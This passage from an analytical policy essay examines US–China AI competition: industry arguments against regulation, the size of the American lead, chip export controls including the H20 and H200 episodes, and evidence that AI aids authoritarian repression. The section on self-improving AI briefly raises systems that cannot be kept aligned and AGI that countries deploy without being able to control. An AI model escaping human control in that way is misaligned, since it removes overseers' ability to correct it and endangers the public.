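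Leach's examples of AI nationalism contain two distinct arguments against heavy regulation. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, focused on speed. He wanted Congress to balance national security and the risk of abuse against preserving the American lead. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company called Deep Media, made an argument about national character that could hold even if regulation caused no delay. He contrasted America's market-driven approach with China's state-driven one and Europe's rights-driven one, and cautioned the senators against adopting rules like China's.

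Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, worried that China was insisting on AI that reinforces the CCP's values, and wanted to promote AI that strengthens open markets, open societies and democracy. His argument rests almost entirely on the values claim, and it does not settle how tightly Congress should regulate American companies. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself.

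Leach concludes that industry witnesses linked American values to unfettered development and that senators then took up the idea. The quotations show that both groups talked this way, but they're weak evidence of who persuaded whom. Coons made his remark at the first hearing and may well have already held the view. Leach doesn't report how often each theme came up or how many statements contradicted it, and no second coder checked the groupings.

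The claim that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the industry also depends on who counts as industry. The appendix classes eight of the 21 witnesses only as technology industry. Three more have that label and another, including Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

### Does regulation cost the lead?

The companies rarely spell out the inference behind their case against regulation, which is that rules slow American developers, Chinese developers catch up or pull ahead, and losing the lead does more damage than the rules would have prevented. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it: that a burst of speed can become a lasting lead, that rules delay developers enough to matter, and that being first improves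 security more than hasty release harms it.

On the first assumption, Abiri points out that American leads have shrunk quickly. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. The gaps narrowed even though private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI.

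The test scores somewhat exaggerate the convergence. When two models approach full marks, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one is still much better at harder work. But estimates in months also point to a small lead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the 2026 gap between frontier models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months, and Anthropic estimated "at least several months".

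A small lead can be used to argue for or against regulation, however. Abiri argues that the United States would be giving up lasting protection for a short-lived advantage. A company lobbyist could argue from the same figure that any rule that delayed American companies by three months would give China the lead. Which argument is stronger depends on what the United States could do with the lead while it lasts. Abiri accepts that a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought something decisive, such as a breakthrough in defence or control over standards.

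Arbel and Tokson, law professors at Alabama and Utah, think the lead is small because knowledge about AI is "leaky". Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Knowledge also leaks through distillation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges.

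In Arbel and Tokson's most interesting example, the leading company tried to keep its methods secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. The company said little about how it had built the model, but the release showed that the approach worked at scale. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. The timing fits Arbel and Tokson's account, though DeepSeek might have been working in that direction already.

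If Chinese labs are partly following American ones, a rule that slows the American frontier slows them as well. The rule would then delay some AI progress worldwide, but the United States would lose much less of its lead than if Chinese labs kept their pace. The companies treat that pace as fixed, so this is a real problem for their inference. But Arbel and Tokson also write that o1 moved the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate rather than follow. To the extent that they do, an American delay gives them time to catch up. A rule's effect on the American lead therefore depends partly on how much Chinese progress still comes from copying, which is hard to measure from outside.

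Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, where the lead rests on factories, capital and know-how that nobody can download. AI methods spread quickly, but the chips remain hard to make. Arbel and Tokson accept that a lasting American lead might depend on chip design, data centres and power generation, and they don't object to industrial policy for these. A requirement to test a model before release doesn't interfere with any of them.

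The hardest case for the critics is AI that improves itself, because a lead of a few months could then matter enormously. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns usually diminish, that hardware and electricity would limit the pace, and that rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. They think a durable lead would require exponential growth. That standard seems too demanding, since a leader could gain a lot from an advantage that lasted only a year or two. They also argue that, whatever the growth rate, nobody knows how to keep self-improving AI aligned with human goals, so it is the worst kind of AI to rush by skipping tests. They compare doing so to stockpiling nuclear weapons before anyone had worked out how to prevent an accidental detonation.

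#### How much time do rules take?

Abiri also disputes the assumption that rules slow developers down much. Abiri writes that companies report smoother development under well-designed governance, and that clear rules remove the uncertainty about liability that can paralyse a firm. Abiri's comparisons include environmental standards, which "did not kill the auto industry".

The comparison is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about AI regulation. Abiri notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment, and cites a 2017 review which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. But car makers plan models years ahead and can design for a standard in advance, while AI developers release new models every few months and face rules that often address abilities nobody has seen yet. A small average effect across past regulations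 also wouldn't show that a particular AI law would cost companies little.

A rule can delay releases without slowing development much. Suppose a law adds two weeks of testing before each release, which is about a fifth of a two-to-three-month lead. If the developer keeps building the next model during testing, each release comes two weeks late, but the delay doesn't build up. A rule that took a twentieth of a lab's engineers and chips away from research would instead slow progress every month. The lab would be two or three weeks behind where it would otherwise have been after one year, and roughly twice that after two. Companies that warn of losing to China seldom say whether they mean delayed releases or slower development.

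The inference also holds only if Chinese developers face lighter rules. But Abiri reports that China's 2023 rules for generative AI require companies to register algorithms, undergo security assessments and keep outputs in line with "core socialist values". American developers face no requirement like the last one. On the other hand, Beijing dropped a plan to license every service before launch, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that its lenient approach may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. So Chinese companies face heavy political requirements and perhaps lighter safety requirements, and it's unclear which take more time to meet.

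A state law on products sold in that state can cover foreign sellers as well as American ones, so a Chinese company selling an AI service in California might have to meet the same requirements as OpenAI. OpenAI would still be at a disadvantage in markets without California's rules or similar ones, and states would struggle to enforce a law against someone who publishes an open-weight model abroad.

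#### Who bears the harm?

The third assumption concerns security. Rules against dangerous uses of AI protect people in the country that adopts them, so dropping the rules exposes those people first. The near-term dangers Abiri identifies are cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation. Next, AI might help people make biological weapons, which few groups outside state laboratories have been able to do. In the long run, Abiri expects competitive pressure to push countries into deploying AGI that they can't control.

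Fast copying further weakens the companies' case. If a rival soon has whatever an American lab builds, a lab that rushes out a poorly safeguarded model gives the United States a brief advantage and gives everyone, rivals included, a dangerous tool. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race gives labs a "convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. They think ordinary competition would leave more room for testing, if only because companies want to avoid liability.

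Abiri goes too far in claiming that each nation's sprint for advantage *guarantees* collective vulnerability. A laboratory may test its models carefully even if no law requires it, and a badly written law may add paperwork without making anyone safer. The security argument also supports only some of the rules that companies have attacked. It is a good reason for something like SB 1047's testing requirement or checks on orders for synthetic DNA, but it has almost no bearing on whether OpenAI should pay newspapers for their articles.

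Arbel and Tokson make a more modest claim that is easier to defend. They think American leadership in AI is worth having, at the margin, but that governments should weigh it alongside the other costs and benefits of a law. Governments already do this when they regulate prescription drugs, coal-fired power plants, toxic chemicals and cars, all of which involve international competition. On this view, a lawmaker can count a delay of some weeks against an AI law and still vote for it.

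### One country, fifty sets of rules

Companies have a better argument against state laws. A model reaches customers in every state over the internet, and its developer can't easily maintain fifty versions of it. If states define a "frontier model" differently, or require different tests and reports, the developer has to satisfy all of them. The strictest large state may end up setting the rules for the whole country, including for people who can't vote there. The legal work also costs roughly the same regardless of a company's size, so it burdens small firms most. Altman raised the concern about smaller companies and researchers at the first of the Senate hearings that Leach studied.

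Given how small the US lead over China is, the argument has some force even for people who reject the slogans. Sending another state attorney general a report that many others already have probably protects nobody, and it takes up the time of engineers who could be doing something useful. Someone can think this is a waste, or that a country competing with China should avoid it, without believing that the race has a finish line.

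The complaint about multiple state regimes, though, supports a single national law. Google asked for something like this when it proposed a "unified national framework". But the moratorium that the House passed would have stopped states from regulating for ten years even if Congress wrote no rules of its own, and OpenAI's alternative to state laws was a voluntary partnership. A company that objects only to the number of regimes should accept one demanding federal law. If it opposes that too, it must think the rules themselves are too burdensome, and it has to rely on the argument about speed again.

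The concern for small firms also applies to some laws more than others. SB 1047 was aimed at powerful models, whose developers can usually afford lawyers. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model would have more to fear from laws on particular uses, such as hiring or lending, which is the kind of rule IBM recommended to the Senate. The trade groups and lobbyists quoted above assert that state laws slow companies down, which is plausible, but they don't estimate how many weeks or staff compliance has taken for either kind of firm. Without an estimate, nobody can say how much of the American lead state laws use up.

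### Does self-interest discredit the argument?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, observed in 2019 that the loudest advocates of the competition argument came mostly from the technology industry and the defence establishment. In a review of writing on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks list as a common criticism that the story serves the commercial interests of technology firms and defence contractors. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that Washington has an open secret: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

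Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, thinks AI labs turned to national security language to keep regulators away, to gain an advantage at home or to profit from geopolitical conflict. She objects to Altman's use of "we" to mean both his company and his country. She thinks investors and companies that sell into a conflict probably care mainly about profit, but she sees in the early writings of Altman and Amodei a deep conviction that whoever gets powerful AI first will win everything. She rejects the rhetoric but shares their belief that AI is too powerful for rivals to have the advantage in it.

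It is hard to infer people's motives from their conduct. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read 2024 essay urging a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He profits if people act on his advice, but someone who sincerely believed the argument would invest in the same things.

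Self-interest helps to predict which policy a company will draw from the shared premise that the United States should lead. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, disagreed and saw an opportunity to spread AI built on American technology, as Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported. Nvidia also argues that America wins by selling. Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese labs that want the same ones, while AMD and Nvidia sell them.

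This pattern is a reason for caution about any one company's recommendation, but it can't show that the premise is false. Whether Chinese labs are three months behind, or whether a testing law would delay American ones, doesn't depend on who profits from the answer. The companies' disagreement makes their claims a little easier to assess, because AMD and Nvidia have a strong incentive to find flaws in Anthropic's case for chip controls, and Anthropic has the same incentive to find flaws in their arguments.

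Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more weight. Su said at the same event that AMD's most advanced chips "should be export controlled", which means accepting lost sales of her best products. The sacrifice is partial, since she wanted room to sell other products and controls also apply to Nvidia, her larger competitor, but her statement is more persuasive than a request for a subsidy. Amodei's support for chip controls is weaker evidence of this kind because other companies would lose the sales.

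The same test applies to the critics. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded two of the research organisations that shaped the Biden administration's chip controls, and it has close links with Anthropic. Transformer's article criticises both the chip controls and Amodei's part in promoting them. If the funding had swayed the author, the article would probably have been gentler.

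A company's self-interest matters most when outsiders can't check its claims. Anyone can compare American and Chinese models, and researchers can estimate chip production from public information. But outsiders can see little of what it takes to comply with a state law, so they mostly have to rely on the companies asking to be exempted. AI companies could make their case much stronger by publishing how many staff hours particular laws have required and how long those laws have delayed releases.

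## How has the framing shaped US policy?

The competition argument entered official policy through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was its chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was its vice chair. The commission published its final report in March 2021. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work made the three claims that Altman later combined. They wrote that China was already a peer in many areas of AI and that the United States had to win. They also called the rivalry "a values competition", because China's use of AI for surveillance and repression set "a chilling precedent" for anyone who cherished individual liberty.

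In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was more careful about democracy than many who came later. It warned that technology had also fuelled extremism at home and that nobody should assume the next wave would favour democracy. It wanted democracies to build privacy protection into AI. But most of the spending it requested would have made sense even for a country indifferent to other countries' political systems. It recommended $40 billion for AI research. It also recommended perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, because a single plant 110 miles across the water from China made most of the world's best chips.

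### How large a lead?

Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, turned the argument for keeping a lead into a principle for export controls. US policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies, and the commission had recommended something similar for chipmaking. Sullivan (2022) abandoned that approach in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, saying the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Officials with a target of two generations can tell when the controls are tight enough, but Sullivan's principle sets no such limit, so any leak becomes a reason for another rule.

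On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's ability to buy advanced AI chips and to make its own. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) led with the military uses of high-end chips. Officials cited surveillance of Chinese citizens as a supporting reason. This may be partly because the statute authorises export controls for national security and foreign policy, so BIS has to justify its rules on those grounds.

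In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to less powerful chips and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. It also added destinations such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, because Chinese buyers had been going through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Sullivan's slogan was "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies, but within a year the controls covered more of them. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he credits the first Trump administration with pioneering this approach when it blocked China from getting extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

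Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 used "democratic" in its most demanding sense. In it, he called for international AI governance in line with democratic values, and a companion framework applied some of those values to the US government, for example by barring agencies from using AI to unlawfully suppress free speech.

The AI diffusion rule, published in Biden's last week in office, went further than any earlier control by covering the whole world. Eighteen allies and partners could import AI chips almost freely, China and other countries under US arms embargoes could not, and all other countries faced limits. India, Poland and Israel were in the middle group, so the tiers did not separate democracies from autocracies. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and complained that the rule had demoted dozens of countries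 to second-tier status.

### From "democratic" to "American"

Donald Trump signed the first AI order of his second term on 23 January 2025. Vice President JD Vance addressed an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, and on the same day Trump ordered a programme to export the American AI stack. Companies in the programme propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications to sell abroad with government support. The wording of the official texts changed over these months.

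| Date | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Commission's opening letter | "The AI future can be democratic" |
| September 2022 | Sullivan's speech | Technologies that work "for, not against, our democracies and security" |
| October 2024 | Biden's memorandum | Governance that "realizes democratic values" |
| 13 January 2025 | White House fact sheet on the diffusion rule | "the world's AI runs on American rails" |
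| 23 January 2025 | Trump's first AI order | "America's global AI dominance" |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | "a race to achieve global dominance" |
| November 2026 | BIS release on new chip rules | "the global adoption of American technology" |

The word "democratic" largely gave way to "American" and "dominance", but less abruptly than the change of president suggests. The line about American rails came from Biden's White House, a week before Trump took office. Biden's officials had wanted both democratic AI and American leadership, and leadership became the priority under Trump.

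The Trump administration also kept the values claim. Vance said in Paris that cheap technology from authoritarian states could chain a country to an "authoritarian master", and promised that American AI would not become a tool of "authoritarian censorship". The Action Plan calls for leading open models "founded on American values" and has the government test Chinese models for CCP talking points. But the values themselves changed. Biden's documents emphasise privacy, civil rights and limits on government, while Trump's emphasise free speech and AI without "ideological bias". The Action Plan also directs the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, which a critic could call ideological too.

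By describing its goal as "American" rather than "democratic" AI, the United States offers other countries less. Since a country like Indonesia can become more democratic but not American, it is left mainly with the role of customer.

### One premise, two policies

People who agree that the United States must lead China in AI can still want opposite rules for chips, because they measure the lead differently.

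Supporters of the denial view see the US lead as a gap between what the two countries can do with AI, and compute as the part of that gap Washington can control. They argue that every advanced chip that reaches China lets a Chinese lab train a larger model, run more experiments or serve more users, so the US should sell China almost none.

On the adoption view, leading in AI means having a larger share of the world's users and developers. People who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch to Huawei's, and their work makes Nvidia's chips more useful to everyone else. Sales also pay for research into the next chip. If American companies leave a market, a Chinese competitor gets the customers, revenue and experience.

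The two views conflict mainly over whether China should be a customer, and much less over third countries. Like Anthropic, the Action Plan supports both chip controls and exports. It calls a failure to meet foreign demand an "unforced error" that would send countries to America's rivals, but it also supports denying advanced compute to adversaries. BIS's latest release states both aims in a single sentence.

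The choice between denying China American chips and encouraging it to adopt them depends largely on whether those chips replace Huawei's or add to them. If a Chinese company would otherwise have bought from Huawei, the sale takes money from Huawei and adds little to China's compute. But if Huawei already sells everything it can make, the American chip adds to China's total. Earlier estimates of Huawei's output suggest that Chinese demand exceeds supply, which favours the denial view in the short run. The adoption view has a better case over a decade, because a guaranteed home market gives Chinese chipmakers reason to build more factories.

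### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rules blocked its earlier China-only products. The chip has roughly a seventh of the computing power of the H100 but plenty of fast memory, so it is poor for training large models and good for running them. In March 2025 Anthropic urged the White House to prepare controls on the H20, arguing that a chip good at running models also helps to improve them, because newer training methods have a model generate huge amounts of text and learn from the results.

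The administration told Nvidia in April that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July the administration changed its mind. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

Officials defended the July decision with the adoption argument. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, judged the race by market share and didn't want to hand Huawei the whole Chinese market, because Huawei could use the revenue to compete elsewhere. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had gone further in May and called the controls a failure. He said they had helped cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% and had spurred on its Chinese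 competitors.

Lutnick could at least say that the H20 was far from America's best chip. That was harder to say of the H200, which has more than six times its computing power. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the terms:

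- Sales must not reduce the supply of chips to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold to US customers for use at home.
- Buyers must follow export compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- The government collects a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country on their way to China.

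Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that sales under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump gave a simpler reason, that the United States was "getting 25% of the chips, in terms of the dollar value" (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). This reason fits neither the denial view nor the adoption view, since a tariff raises money on any sale, including one that damages national security.

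Both Democrats and Republicans opposed the decision. Amodei compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Matt Pottinger, his co-author on the 2025 op-ed, told Congress that the H200 would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization" in areas such as cyber warfare and autonomous drones. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress 30 days to block a licence, much as it can block arms sales, and ban sales of anything more powerful than the H200.

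Esposito and Sergi cite reports that Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* puts China's stock of domestically designed AI chips in October 2026 at the equivalent of about one million H100s. By BIS's measure, an H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so filling those orders would have added roughly twice the computing power of that domestic stock.

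That didn't happen, mostly because China's government wanted companies to use domestic chips and let them import the H200 only in exceptional cases. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three unnamed people, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found in July that the group of licensed buyers was growing but deliveries remained negligible. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but each had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

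Reuters reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if all the chips in Hong Kong had been sold that quarter, they would have cost $4,000 each, and an H200 costs several times that.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang, the most vocal advocate of the sales, had left the week before.

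The episode weakened the case for the adoption view as applied to China. Its supporters assumed that Chinese companies would come to depend on American chips if Washington allowed the sales, but Beijing understood the plan, which Lutnick had described on television, and refused the chips. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting them because it wanted independence in semiconductors. The denial side can't claim much of a victory either, because China's own import policy kept the H200 out for most of 2026.

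### The rules in late November 2026

In mid-November, BIS issued its broadest chip rule since the diffusion rule. The new rule took effect on 19 November and mainly targets the renting of restricted chips abroad. BIS's 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China but left unclear whether that included computing sold as a service. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

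With the new rule in force, the position is roughly this:

- Direct sales to China: the H200 and comparable chips are still subject to case-by-case review, though Nvidia has stopped shipping them. Washington has never approved Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips.
- Rented computing: exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Centres that already do so have 90 days to get one.
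- Other destinations: chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence unless the recipient is a US-based company and the supplier files monthly reports. The United Arab Emirates has a similar requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies.
- Chip factories: firms that make or package advanced chips need a licence to transfer them if BIS hasn't approved or authorised the designer.
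- The diffusion rule: BIS has formally repealed it, including its control on exporting model weights.

The licence requirement starts at computing power equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the diffusion rule let companies export more than twice that without a licence. The administration repealed the diffusion rule, saying it insulted America's partners, but now requires licences for Brazil and Indonesia, both democracies. Its stated reason, that chips sent to these countries are especially likely to end up with prohibited users, does not depend on how a country is governed.

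The rule may not survive in this form. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations, and it had asked Congress for a law to change that, but Congress hasn't passed one. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has authority for everything in the rule. BIS also maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, though some data centres have built a business on it. BIS (2026) described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, wording that WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

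### What have the controls done?

Export controls have kept China short of compute. ChinaTalk estimates that the United States has the equivalent of more than 30 million H100s. China has about a million domestic equivalents, almost another million that its companies can rent in South-East Asia, and an uncertain number of imported chips. Even on pessimistic assumptions, the American advantage is about tenfold. Some gap would exist without controls, since American companies have spent far more on data centres. But Chinese companies' orders for two million H200s suggest that they would have bought far more chips if both governments had let them.

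A tenfold advantage in compute has not produced a long lead in models. At Harvard on 5 October 2026, Sullivan put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He had good reason to make the policy he designed look successful, so he probably wasn't understating the lead. His figure is close to Anthropic's and higher than Asia Society's. The lead might have been smaller or vanished without the controls, but nobody can test that. The usual explanations for the small gap, distillation and rented or smuggled chips, are also reasons to think the controls had less effect than their designers intended.

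The dispute over whether the controls help Chinese chipmakers began when the controls were introduced. On the day of Sullivan's speech, ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) warned that limiting sales of older chipmaking equipment would hurt American firms and might do little to stop Chinese ones from innovating. Huang's argument about market share is similar, and Huawei's growing sales of AI chips are consistent with it.

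But the sales alone can't show how much of the growth the controls caused. China's 2017 AI plan listed high-end chips as a weakness five years before the October 2022 rules, and Beijing was already subsidising the industry. The H200 provides better evidence. When Washington lifted its restriction on the chip, Chinese companies were willing to go back to Nvidia, but their government stopped most of them. This suggests that by 2026 the push for self-sufficiency no longer depended on what Washington did. Beijing may still have pushed so hard in the first place because of the earlier controls, in which case selling chips now comes too late to undo their effect.

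Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said in November that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that US chip sales to China would hold back the country's industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

The argument that Nvidia needs Chinese revenue to stay ahead also looks weak at the moment. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Kress replied that Nvidia's order backlog was so long that total revenue wouldn't change, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, other customers will buy the chips China can't have, though that would change if demand elsewhere fell.

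Export controls on chips give Chinese manufacturers more customers, whom they would find harder to serve if chipmaking tools were blocked too. Since 2022 the United States and its allies have restricted chips fairly tightly but left a large gap in their controls on tools. China imported about 90 immersion lithography systems a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of all those exported by ASML, the Dutch company that makes them. These machines are a generation older than the extreme ultraviolet ones that China can't buy, but they can still print advanced chips with more effort. Nick Brown, an American technology policy researcher who wants to ban the sales, told ChinaTalk that at this rate China could approach the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade.

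That is one advocate's projection, and ten years is a long time in this industry. But shielding Chinese chipmakers from Nvidia at home while steadily supplying them with foreign machines might well speed up their progress. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would cut off both the machines and their servicing if the Dutch and other allies agree. Doing so would probably set China back some years. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a CSIS report, Wessner (2026) accepts that controls can delay China but thinks they can't secure lasting American leadership. Wessner wants Washington to keep controls targeted and invest steadily in innovation at home. The commission had asked for much the same investment in 2021.

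## Does AI strengthen authoritarian rule, and do Chinese exports spread it?

Supporters of chip controls defend them on moral as well as military grounds. The moral argument usually combines three claims that need separate evidence: that AI helps autocrats keep power, that Chinese technology makes other countries more autocratic, and that a Chinese lead in frontier models would make either problem worse. The evidence is weaker for the second claim than for the first, and weakest for the third, which is the only one that bears directly on who should lead in AI.

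### Why repression takes so many people

A government that wants to control its population has to identify its opponents, decide which to act against, and then act. This used to take the cooperation of a great many people, such as informers, censors, officers who followed suspects and police who broke up protests. Some of them missed things or sympathised with the people they were watching.

AI can do much of the work of finding people to target. Facial recognition can match a face on a street camera to an identity photograph, and a language model can read far more messages than any office of censors could. The remaining officers can then concentrate on the people the software flags. But people still have to make the arrests and guard the prisons. Anthropic's worry about human enforcers mostly concerns future systems that could do more of this work.

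In Xinjiang, the region of western China where the government has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale, police used software mainly to find people to investigate. For *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered a phone app that connected officers there to a central data system. The system flagged people for mostly lawful behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding the front door. Officers then investigated and entered what they found. The technology let the state watch more people more closely, but at that stage it wasn't replacing the police. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, two scholars of Chinese policy in the region, counted tens of thousands of newly advertised security jobs there in 2016 and 2017.

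### Facial recognition and unrest in China

It is hard to tell from Xinjiang how much difference the technology made on top of the camps, checkpoints and extra officers. Better evidence comes from comparing places across China that bought different amounts of it. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 episodes of unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. They identified about 28,000 contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition AI companies.

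Security agencies bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a district that usually contains a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much something varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest.

Some other local change could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To check, the researchers looked at unrest predicted by the weather, which police budgets don't affect. Thunder on a day when people were protesting elsewhere in China was one of the best predictors. This method gave a larger estimate of the effect on purchases, roughly 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

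It is harder to show that the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause it. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied how unrest responded to weather that favoured it. Where police had accumulated one standard deviation more AI, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where they had built up both AI and high-resolution cameras, it was about half as large. Cameras alone didn't reduce the effect, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools. The latter result makes it less likely that well-run local governments simply had both more technology and less unrest.

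Police departments that bought AI hired fewer people the following year, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. This is the best direct evidence that automation reduces the number of people needed for repression.

These results make the first claim fairly convincing for facial recognition in China. They are less precise than they appear from the headline figures, since the one-quarter reduction is only marginally significant in the simplest analysis, though the evidence for it is stronger with some added controls. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial and central authorities, and in Xinjiang the provincial government issued almost 40% of the security contracts. A fall in local unrest also doesn't establish that the regime will last longer, and Beraja and colleagues say explicitly that they don't think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

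They also found that repression helped the companies. Within two years of winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some were for commercial customers. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

Data probably explains part of this. One police department in Heilongjiang, a north-eastern province, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people, and a company that builds such a system can learn from the data it handles. This counts against the assumption that repression prevents autocracies from innovating. It is unclear how far this advantage extends beyond facial recognition. Street-camera footage is well suited to training facial recognition systems, but language models learn mostly from text, and their developers are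 held back more by a shortage of chips than by a shortage of video.

### Can rulers trust the software?

An autocrat who faces less unrest can still govern badly, and *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could make the problem worse. In its account, democratic leaders learn from elections, newspapers and opposition parties when a policy is failing, though the signals are noisy. Autocrats suppress much of this information, so they have to find other ways to learn what their citizens think and what their officials are doing.

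Farrell and colleagues think machine learning may reflect a ruler's own beliefs rather than public opinion, although it seems to offer a way to measure that opinion without letting the public organise. For example, police might train a system on past arrest records to find dissidents. If they used to arrest members of one ethnic group on weak grounds, the system would flag more members of that group. Officers would then arrest them, and the new arrests would seem to confirm the system's predictions. The same thing can happen in a democracy, but there the people harmed can protest, sue or talk to a journalist with some chance of success.

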